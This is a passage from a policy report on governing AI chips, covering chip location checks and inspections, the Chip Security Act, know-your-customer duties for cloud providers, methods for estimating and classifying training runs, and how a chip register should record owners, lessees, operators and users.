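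Nvidia offers the service to chip owners as well as operators. A financing vehicle could therefore require its lessee to enrol the leased machines and share the reports. The vehicle has its own reason to do so, because the chips are its lenders' collateral.

### Evidence from the site

Electricity use can reveal a large data centre whatever its operator reports. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), utilities already meter power use, and infrared cameras can detect the heat of an undeclared site. But other kinds of large-scale computing, such as climate simulation, also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based methods mistake them for AI training.

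A regulator can also use a site's power to roughly estimate how many chips it could run. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI works out to about 920 H100e per megawatt, but an older or less efficient mix of chips would give a much lower figure.

Power data may not reveal that chips have left a data centre. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the landlord of a Malaysian data centre ended its contract with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected smuggling, and reallocated 68.4 megawatts. That is enough for about 63,000 H100e at OpenAI's ratio. If the next tenant installed a similar number of chips, the site's electricity use and a satellite image of its roof might look much the same as before, and neither would show where Megaspeed's chips had gone. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says Nvidia has counted every one of its chips there.

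Import records help at an earlier stage. In its analysis of how restricted chips reach China, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Tom's Hardware identifies the company as Megaspeed. Such records can show who bought chips and which country they entered, but not where they went afterwards. American authorities have therefore also hidden tracking devices in some server shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). These trackers cover shipping, which delay-based checks largely miss because a chip can't respond to a challenge while it is packed in a crate.

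### Inspections

A physical inspection can show whether the expected chips are in the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares inspections with the alternatives. The table gives the paper's ratings.

| Method | What happens | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | An auditor traces a sample of chips through sales and shipping papers | Low | Not invasive |
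| On-site inspection | An inspector checks serial numbers in the data centre | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | An inspector views the data centre by video | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | The holder must send back selected chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
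| Delay-based verification | The chip answers a trusted server, which times the reply | High | Not invasive |

CSET has less confidence in "mail-in inspections" than the other report does, and considers delay-based checks more robust. Both reports propose using delay-based checks widely and keeping physical inspections mainly for suspicious cases, since visiting every site would take too many inspectors.

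Even an on-site inspector can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who accompanies the inspector, looking for tampered labels and testing whether the machines work.

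An inspector can test a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of a large cluster's chips were fakes, testing 30 at random would miss all of them only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If only 1% were fakes, the same test would miss them 74% of the time, and the inspector would need to test about 300 chips to reduce that to about 5%.

The inspector also needs to know which chips should be there. BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer over time, not how many are at each site now. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from certain approved foreign data centres, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending such duties to others.

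### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable. Either timed replies from the chip or periodic inspections could meet this requirement. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

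Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text does not require inspections to be random or at short notice. An operator that knew the inspection date could bring chips back or hide the evidence that they had gone.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, with few changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill. If it does so around the end of the year and keeps the one-year period, the requirement could start as late as the end of 2027 or early 2028.

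The committee's text applies only to chips sent or transferred abroad, so the act would not let the United States locate every AI chip. It would not cover the hypothetical developer's 120,000 H100s if they stayed in an American data centre.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But Nvidia now requires many of its customers to use tracking software, as it announced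 on 30 November, which makes the trade group's objection harder to sustain.

A compulsory mechanism could also give attackers a new way in, and Nvidia says its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, part of a campaign for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. But the clause it quotes only prevents the act from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a company could apparently still choose to add one.

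A location check does not require the power to switch off a chip, so the clause addresses part of the objection. Companies still have some reason to worry about later laws. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

Trade groups also fear losing foreign sales. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives said compulsory tracking would discourage exports. The bill's supporters say that on-site audits would protect customers whose data centres are disconnected from the internet, but audits would not reassure a foreign government that objects to any American inspection.

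### Chips that cannot sign a reply

Many chips already in use lack some of these functions. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but offers no attestation for them. Nvidia's list of supported chips does not include the A100, an older model still in commercial use.

Inspectors can already count older chips, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators could add a separate security processor to existing machines. Alpay and Alpay's method needs no signing key and worked on a V100, which is several generations old, but the operator has to let the test run.

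The Chip Security Act might not require any of this for chips already abroad. The committee's text covers them if someone re-exports or transfers them. If "transfer" means the same as in the remote-access rule, leasing one of these chips to a new user could bring it under the act, while a leaseback to the same user probably would not.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because they may have left no reliable records. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Most AI computing capacity is in a fairly small number of large data centres, so inspectors could start there and cover much of the world's capacity without first finding every small cluster.

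### The right place, an unknown user

A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A reliable location would still give a regulator a site to inspect, an operator to question and a government to contact, though the article treats uncertainty about the user as a reason not to track chips. The chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta would pass every location check because they are where Indosat installed them. To learn who was using them, officials would need Indosat's customer records or evidence from the computing work itself.

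## How can a regulator find out who is using chips, and for what?

Indosat's records could show that INF Tech was a customer, but not whether it was training a model or answering users' queries. A regulator would have to get most of the evidence of how the chips were used from the machines themselves.

### From the contract to the ultimate controller

Anti-money-laundering standards require banks to verify their customers' identities and keep records. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) recommends that cloud companies run similar know-your-customer checks on customers who use very large amounts of AI computing capacity.

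Suppose a new company in Singapore asks a cloud provider for 5,000 H100s. A thorough check would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider confirms that the company exists and that the person signing the contract can act for it.
2. It traces the shareholders until it reaches the people or organisations that ultimately own or control the company, known as its beneficial owners.
3. It asks who manages the company and who pays its bills, since a list of shareholders may leave out the person in charge.
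4. It asks whether the company will use the chips itself. If the company plans to sublet them, each large recipient goes through the same checks.
5. It records what the chips are for, and repeats the checks when the owners or recipients change.

Cloud companies already collect some of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and the IP addresses customers log in from, but warns that customers can fake much of this information. For the largest customers, the paper suggests copying banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's beneficial owners.

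That would be excessive for a student renting one chip, but reasonable for a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $350 million in cloud fees, at $5 per chip-hour. At about $3.70, the rate Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay Lambda, it would still cost about $260 million. In 2023 customers usually had to negotiate with the provider for more than 512 chips, so the provider's staff would know something about a large customer before any formal check.

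Subletting makes it much harder to identify who is using chips. A neocloud that rents chips to Microsoft, for example, couldn't identify Microsoft's customers if Microsoft refused to name them, as resellers may. A regulator could instead have Microsoft report those customers directly to the regulator, under a reference number for the neocloud's contract. The neocloud would then only need to confirm that Microsoft had filed the report.

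Know-your-customer checks also add little when a developer runs the machines itself. In the Valor leases, the lessor can name xAI's subsidiary as its lessee but may know nothing about the subsidiary's work. When Google and Meta use their own chips, there is no outside provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that the checks should also cover a company's internal use, because otherwise the company could escape them by not calling itself a customer. Even then, the regulator would rely on the developer's own account unless it could inspect the site or get evidence from the chips.

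### Which customers to check

Heim and Egan would apply the checks only to customers that reach 10²⁶ operations. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer that reached 100% without passing the checks. The checks would affect very few customers. Rules on financial crime apply to far more, and complying with them cost American and Canadian institutions an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022.

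A check at 100% of the threshold comes late, though, because by then the customer has done enough computation to train the model. The size of the order gives an earlier warning, so a provider could complete the checks before handing over any cluster large enough to reach the threshold within a few months.

Heim and Egan argue that compliance costs would fall only on companies that can afford them. This is convincing for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but much less so for section 744.24, under which a data centre can cross the threshold with 758 H100s. A small operator with a few foreign customers may have no compliance staff. Regulators could reduce the cost by letting several providers rely on the same verified customer record.

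### The American proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), foreign resellers of their services would have had to do the same, and the checks would have covered beneficial owners. The proposal would also have required reports on foreign customers' large training runs, as Executive Order 14110 had called for.

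The proposal relied on emergency economic powers instead of export-control law, so it did not depend on whether renting out a chip counts as an export. That question is now a problem for section 744.24.

It also covered far more than AI. Its identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and applied to every foreign customer who rented any amount of computing infrastructure. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* says providers would have had to track all their customers' identities and make sure that foreign resellers had identification programmes too.

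i2Coalition (2024), a group of internet infrastructure companies, objected, telling the Commerce Department it had "grave concerns" about the effect on companies and on users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. This objection is strongest for small customers, whose records would be of almost no use in overseeing AI. It is weaker for a company renting 10,000 chips, which already has a detailed contract with its provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes checks only for customers who use computing capacity at the scale of frontier AI, which avoids much of the problem.

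In other ways the proposal was too narrow for AI oversight. It did not require identity checks on American customers. Officials could have made a provider restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but could not have stopped a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse the model later.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 had removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training, but not necessarily for the identity checks, which also rested on the 2021 order.

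Ansari takes the revoked order as evidence that reporting by cloud providers is feasible. This seems too generous, because if the customer rule never took effect, no provider ever had to show that it could comply.

### The Cloud Security Act

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican John Moolenaar, proposed a more modest bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. American law generally prohibits these companies from giving customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), published by Gottheimer's office. A company that reports a suspicious customer therefore takes a legal risk.

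Accounts of the bill differ on whether it would impose a duty. Moolenaar said in the same press release that it would "require" cloud companies to verify users' identities, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also described it as requiring know-your-customer rules. That description fits an earlier draft dated January 2026, the House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), which would have made American providers verify their foreign customers and notify intelligence and cybersecurity agencies about certain ones.

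The *Cloud Security Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) reached the House on 30 June and went to the Judiciary Committee. Its official record gives its purpose as providing "exceptions for notifications" to the government, and lists amendments to the section of the US Code that restricts disclosure of customer records. The bill therefore seems to permit reporting but not to require identity checks.

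Permission to report a customer would help a provider that wants to do so but fears being sued, though not one that would rather not know what its customers are doing. A provider that depended on one customer as heavily as CoreWeave depends on Microsoft would risk most of its revenue by reporting that customer. Heim and Egan also note that some companies follow only the letter of the law, and that directors' duties to shareholders can reinforce this tendency. A compulsory report with a fixed trigger would weaken the incentive to stay silent, because the provider could tell the customer that it had no choice and that its competitors had to report too.

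### What a provider can measure

A provider can learn a lot about a customer's work without reading the customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* bases its account on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers. Together with Heim and Egan's list of warning signs, it suggests the following kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it helps to show | Main limit |
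|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and type of chip | The most computation the customer could have done | The same bill can cover any kind of work |
| Layout of the cluster | Whether the chips could work together on one large job | A cluster built for training can also serve users |
| Power use | How busy the machines are | Power does not rise in step with computation |
| Traffic between machines | Whether they are working on the same job | A customer could change the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
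| Traffic to the internet | Whether the machines are answering many outside users | Some training also involves outside connections |
| Length of each job | Whether one task ran for weeks | A customer with dedicated machines may schedule its own jobs |
| Activity inside each chip | How much arithmetic it does and how it uses memory | Only some providers collect it, and it may reveal trade secrets |

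Providers already have billing records, which customers can hardly falsify. Providers also commonly monitor power and network traffic to keep their machines working. Some customers use "confidential computing", which protects their work inside the hardware so that even the provider can't read it. The provider would still know how many chips these customers rented and for how long.

### How large could a training run be?

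Chip-hours are enough to estimate the most computation a customer could have done. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The developer could therefore have trained a model with about three times the 10²⁶ operations that make it subject to California's law.

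The 40% is an estimate, so this is a likely maximum, not a strict one. At full speed, the chips could do 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. A provider that measures how busy the chips were can replace the 40% with a more accurate figure.

The calculation is sensitive enough that published examples can be wrong. *Governing Through the Cloud* says a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% of their rated speed, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Those figures give about 1.6 × 10²⁶, so 38,000 chips would be enough.

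A strict maximum is most useful for ruling customers out. In 90 days, the Singapore company's 5,000 H100s could do at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, even at full 8-bit speed. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the company did not carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations on these machines, without examining the company's work.

A bill for a customer above the maximum is consistent with several uses of the chips. Suppose three developers each rent 100,000 H100s for 90 days, do 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations and receive the same bill. The first trains a single model and has to comply with the state laws. The second trains ten models with 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations each, so all ten are above the EU's threshold but below California's. The third answers users' queries and trains nothing.

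### Training a model or serving users

Monitoring network traffic is probably the best way to distinguish large training runs from other uses without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange updates to the same model. Heim and Egan expect this to produce heavy, regular traffic within the cluster and little traffic to the outside.

A service that answers queries can run many separate copies of a model, each on a small group of chips. It needs fast links only within each group, but it sends a steady flow of answers to many internet addresses. Its activity may also fall at night, when fewer people use it. Training activity also falls when faults stop a run, but at less regular times.

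Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from serving users. During this training, a model produces many answers, and the developer adjusts the model according to how good they are. The machines producing the answers may look much like machines serving users, except that they have no outside customers. California counts reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute, so a provider that classified this work as serving would underestimate that total.

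A provider could also limit the traffic instead of monitoring it. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. The provider would not need access to the customer's code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. The limit would suit chips rented only for serving users, but a developer that switches chips between training and serving would lose much of the benefit of renting them.

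### Experiments on classifying work

Researchers have tried to recognise types of work automatically. The MIT Supercloud Dataset contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, such as how heavily each job used the machines. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, classifiers trained on this data reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures (basic model designs). Other researchers reached similar accuracy with other kinds of high-performance computing, some using only power measurements.

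Ansari describes the MIT result as 95% accuracy in "identifying AI training". A regulator would want to know whether a large cluster is training one model or serving users, and neither account gives an error rate for that. High accuracy at telling designs apart would not show how well the method distinguishes training from serving.

The experiments were also easier than real monitoring would be. Researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, so they knew what each job was and probably used more standard software than real customers do. They tested only a few types and sizes of machine. Ansari adds that no one has systematically tested how well classifiers work when customers try to disguise their jobs.

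Even a 5% error rate could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, and ten are training runs that customers have to report. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of job would, on average, flag 9.5 of the ten and 49.5 of the other 990, so about five out of six flags would be false.

A provider should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that large customers first declare what they are doing. The provider would compare the declaration with its measurements, and investigate if the two did not match or the classifier was unsure. Occasional checks could be enough for less risky work, much as tax authorities audit only some returns.

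The same experiments give customers reason to worry about trade secrets. If measurements of a chip's activity can help identify a model's design, they are sensitive even though they contain no code or data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to developers whose models compete with their own. To limit this risk, a rule could have providers check chip-hours and network traffic first, and collect detailed measurements only if serious doubt remains about how the chips are being used. It could also bar a provider's own AI teams from seeing the detailed measurements.

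### Counting operations on the chip

On-chip meters would directly count the operations each chip performed, and a regulator could add up the counts for a cluster. Metering would be most useful for leased machines that the developer runs itself, since no cloud company has billing records for them. However, a total count, like a bill, does not show what the operations were for.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, power and data transfers, according to Ansari. Engineers designed them for finding faults, and software with enough access to the chip can read them. A regulator using them would have to trust whoever controls that software, who might be the AI developer if the machines are leased. Ansari considers the counters suitable for domestic rules when providers cooperate, but weak against anyone trying to falsify the count.

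A more secure design would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would need at most:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

That is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The blocks would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and once it runs out the chip would need a new licence to continue. A regulator would have to trust the chip's designer to build the blocks correctly, and customers would have to trust the organisation that issues the licences. Such licensing goes well beyond measuring use, and would revive the industry's objection to kill switches.

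Secure metering does not exist yet. Ansari rates it as needing more research, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it. Getting it into enough chips could take another four years. Until then, regulators would have to use existing counters or none.

### Signed records of the work

A signed workload record would show what a machine had run. The hardware would sign it with a private key, so anyone could detect later changes. The record might include the length of a job and digital fingerprints of the program, the training data and the model's weights at several points. A fingerprint lets an inspector check whether a file matches the record, but does not reveal the file's contents.

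The H100 and some processors from AMD and Intel already have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that can prove which code it is running while keeping the code and data private. Cloud companies increasingly offer it to customers. But *Governing Through the Cloud* found that researchers had done less work on private checks of training than on checks of finished models, and that no one had fully tested these techniques in commercial use. One published method for checking which data a developer used requires the developer to show sensitive data to the inspector.

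A regulator would have to trust the chip's maker and trust that its private key is protected. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government, though a national regulator checking a company would usually face a less capable opponent.

The records also have to be complete, since a developer could report one job truthfully and leave out another. Scher and Thiergart would check for this by accounting for every chip-hour. In the example above, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. Suppose inspectors confirm what the chips did for 206 million of them. The remaining 10 million allow at most 7.1 × 10²⁵ operations, even at full 8-bit speed, which is too few for a hidden run of 10²⁶.

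Inspectors could check the records by repeating some of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted to keep the developer's model and data secret. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very difficult to arrange between rival countries. It might be easier between a developer and its own government, but the developer could still object to moving its most valuable files to another site.

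### Adding a secure processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a separate secure processor between an AI chip and the rest of the system. The processor could monitor the chip's instructions and data transfers, count operations, save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can connect to. By comparing the memory with the job the user declared, the processor could help show an inspector whether the chip was doing that job, without revealing the user's model.

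The processor would be inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. A regulator would have to trust the enclosure, the processor's design and the software that sets its rules. Researchers have proposed using published designs that outside experts could examine. Users would have to accept some risk that a false alarm would ruin an expensive chip.

Putting all the checks in one processor makes them easier to protect than spreading them across thousands of blocks on a chip, but a single flaw could then defeat them all. Ansari notes that no one has yet published how much the processor would slow the chip down.

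In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version of FlexHEG could take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips. That version would be especially valuable because regulators would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. But in April 2026, Ansari still placed FlexHEG among the designs that needed more research, and no regulator can rely on it yet.

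### Adding up several providers' reports

Dividing work among sites weakens checks by any single provider, but a regulator can recover the total by collecting reports from all of them.

For example, the hypothetical developer that rented 40,000 H100s from each of three cloud companies might use them for 30 days. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, each provider's chips would do about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold in the state laws. The three reports add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Each report should give the number of chips and the dates as well as the total, so that officials can see how much capacity the developer had at once.

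The reports all have to name the customer in the same way. If the developer signed the three contracts through three subsidiaries, officials couldn't add them up unless each provider had traced its customer to the same ultimate parent company. Accurate measurements of computation therefore depend on good know-your-customer checks. The reporting threshold for providers would also have to be low, as it is in the model definition.

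A pooled total, like a single bill, doesn't show what the developer used the chips for. The developer might have trained three separate models, or used two of the clusters to serve users. The total gives officials a reason to ask which it was, and the providers' network records could help them check the answer.

Competition law complicates pooling, because cloud companies should not tell each other who their customers are or how much those customers rent. Heim and Egan suggest sending the information only to the government. Alternatively, providers could use "private set intersection", a cryptographic method for comparing lists without revealing them in full, to find out whether a customer close to the threshold also rents large amounts elsewhere.

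Heim and Egan would also have American providers report every six months how much capacity they rent to each region, including to customers below the threshold. These figures would not identify a developer, but a sudden increase in one region could show officials where to look more closely.

A national pool leaves out providers that do not have to report to it. Heim and Egan warn that if the United States acted alone, developers might choose foreign providers, and American providers might transfer ownership of their overseas data centres to foreign companies outside the rules. The pooled total would then fall even if every customer kept using the same chips.

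## What should a chip register record?

Even a complete set of reports from cloud providers would leave out chips that developers run themselves and chips in a warehouse. A chip register instead starts from a list of the chips that exist. It can record each chip's owner, site, operator, lessee and user, and what the chip is used for. Nearly all the published proposals include the owner or the site, but few include the lessee. Without the lessee, a register would show the sale in a leaseback but not that the seller still leases the chips.

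### What the proposals would record

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check that developers follow rules on large training runs. Inspectors would need to know which chips each developer owns to examine a random sample. Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would have to produce a matching training record. Shavit estimates that inspecting about 6,000 chips a year, out of 10 million, would give a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days of its end, any run that clearly exceeded about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

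The plan fits a developer that owns its chips. Shavit treats a matching serial number as confirmation that the developer still owns the chip and has not secretly resold it. After a sale and leaseback, the chip would stay in the same building, so its number would still match, but the developer would no longer own it. If the register showed the new owner, an inspector might ask a financing vehicle for the records of a training run it knew nothing about.

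*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes an international register to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers of AI chips. If a developer sold its chips to a financing vehicle and leased them back, it would presumably count as a seller, but it is unclear whether the lease would count as a transfer. The paper also proposes that cloud providers report on their large customers, to show who uses rented chips, but these reports would not cover a leaseback in which the developer runs the machines itself.

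Scher and Thiergart describe a register of owners and locations, which companies would update after each sale. After a leaseback, the register would show a new owner but the same location. Chips sold to an ordinary buyer usually move, so an official who noticed this could ask the new owner who was using the chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a register in less than a year, assuming strong political support.

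Another proposal, for an international non-profit registry, would also record rentals, treating each as a temporary transfer with the renter's identity and an end date. A leaseback would then appear as a sale to the vehicle and a rental back to the developer, both entered on the same day. Companies would also have to declare who was behind a shell company that bought chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has the longest list of fields: serial numbers, ownership history, transfers, place of use and declared purpose. Certified auditors would visit large data centres to check that chips were being used for their declared purpose. One stated aim is to record who controls each chip. This could cover a lessee, but "control" is as ambiguous here as in the ownership thresholds discussed earlier.

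### Responsibility in draft international agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban the largest training runs. States would have the main duties and would be responsible for chips by territory, so a chip's owner would hardly matter. Each state would have to ensure that every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) in its jurisdiction was in a facility it had declared to an international technical body.

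Each state would send that body a register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Article V requires the register to list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network links, but not their owner or lessee.

A leaseback would therefore not change the register. Companies could keep owning their chips, although the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger monitored facility and use it remotely. The technical body could require the facility's operator to declare what the chips were doing, and then rerun some of the work to check.

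The body would probably still learn about the sale, because Article VI requires its authorisation for sales and transfers of chips. It would normally approve a sale within or between participating states. The article does not mention leases, so the body might know that a vehicle had bought the chips but not that the seller had leased them back.

Assigning duties by territory is harder when a developer works remotely. States would also have to report training runs above 10²² operations by any entity in their jurisdiction. If a developer in one country trained a model on chips in another, the second country would declare the facility, and both might have to report the run. The technical body would need a way to recognise the two reports as one run. Each government might also leave the report to the other.

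*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, makes the latest holder in a chip's chain of custody responsible if someone diverts the chip. This gives each company a reason to watch where its chips go, but after a leaseback "holder" could mean either the vehicle that owns the chips or the company that has the machines. The company with the machines is the better choice because the aim is to prevent diversion.

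| Proposal | Main fields | What a leaseback would change |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Serial number, owner | Owner, if someone reports the sale |
| Sastry and colleagues | Chip identifier, transfers | Owner; lessee only if a lease counts as a transfer |
| Scher and Thiergart | Owner, location | Owner, while the location stays the same |
| Non-profit registry body | Chip identifier, owner, renter | Owner and renter |
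| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Serial number, ownership history, transfers, place of use, purpose | Owner; perhaps also who controls the chip |
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, quantity, serial number, network links | Nothing in the register, but the sale needs authorisation |

### An identifier that stays with the chip

All of these registers need to identify individual chips reliably. Stickers are not enough, since the alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case copied them. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat.

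Many chips carry a more durable number, an electronic chip ID burned into the silicon at the factory. The ID usually encodes the production batch, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. The blogger nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC almost certainly has a complete archive of these numbers, but infers this from industry practice and cites no confirmation from TSMC.

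Such an archive would show how many chips are missing from a register. Without it, officials might find 9 million chips and not know whether another 1 million existed. nacicankaya suggests that TSMC publish a short digital fingerprint of the archive. Outsiders could then tell if someone later altered or deleted an entry.

A register also has to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's B200, for example, joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and each piece could have its own number. If one company counted packages and another counted pieces of silicon, the second would report twice as many chips for the same machines.

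### Owners, users or both

An owners-only register has a good chance of being complete. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023, so a register could start at the factory and follow each sale until someone destroys the chip. It would include idle chips and chips in storage, which have no user to report them. Ownership is also better documented than use and changes less often. The register would contain little information about anyone's research.

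A users-only register would directly identify the companies whose work creates the risk. It would treat developers the same way whether they own their chips, sell and lease them back, or rent from a cloud provider. It could also be small, because a few dozen reports might cover most of the world's frontier AI development.

An owners-only register often names a company that knows little about how the chips are used. A users-only register would name the right companies, but officials would have no list of chips to check the reports against, so they could not tell when a user was missing. A register should therefore record both, though it could name an owner for every AI chip in a data centre and a user only for larger leases and rentals. It should also name the operator, which usually knows who supplied the machines and who sends them work.

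### A sample entry

The following example entry uses hypothetical companies. Developer A buys 10,000 H100s and places them in a data centre that Operator O runs. In June, Developer A sells all of them to Vehicle V, an unrelated financing company, and leases them back for three years. In September, Developer A sublets 4,000 of them to Developer B for six months.

| Date and event | Serial numbers | Owner | Lessee | Site and operator | User | Declared purpose |
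|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: A buys the chips | 1–10,000 | A | None | Site 7, O | A | Training |
| 1 June: A sells the chips to V | 1–10,000 | V | None yet | Site 7, O | A | Training |
| 1 June: V leases them back to A | 1–10,000 | V | A, for three years | Site 7, O | A | Training |
| 1 September: A keeps 6,000 | 1–6,000 | V | A | Site 7, O | A | Training |
| 1 September: A sublets 4,000 | 6,001–10,000 | V | A, then B for six months | Site 7, O | B | Serving users |

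An owners-only register would show one change after March, from A to V. A users-only register would show no change in June, because A kept using every chip, but would show B's arrival in September. A site register like MIRI's would have the same entry throughout.

The entry has to keep its history. If the September update replaced the June one, officials investigating a model in December could not tell whose work chip 7,500 was doing in August. The June purchase and lease also have to be recorded together. If V reported its purchase but nobody reported the lease, the register would show a financing company with 10,000 chips and no explanation of why A was still using them.

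### Matching the reports

Suppose that V, O, A and B each report their position on 30 September. V reports that it owns 10,000 chips, O that it operates 10,000, A that it uses 6,000 and B that it uses 4,000. If an official simply added the reports, the total would be:

10,000 + 10,000 + 6,000 + 4,000 = 30,000

There are only 10,000 chips. Serial numbers let the official group the reports by chip and find the national total without counting any chip twice. For a user's total, the official counts only the chips with that company in the "user" field, so A has 6,000 and B has 4,000. A's lease of the other 4,000 stays on record but doesn't add to its use.

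The reporting dates also have to match. If V reported its position on 31 May and A reported on 1 June, both reports would be correct, but neither would list itself as the owner. A common reporting date prevents most of these false alarms.

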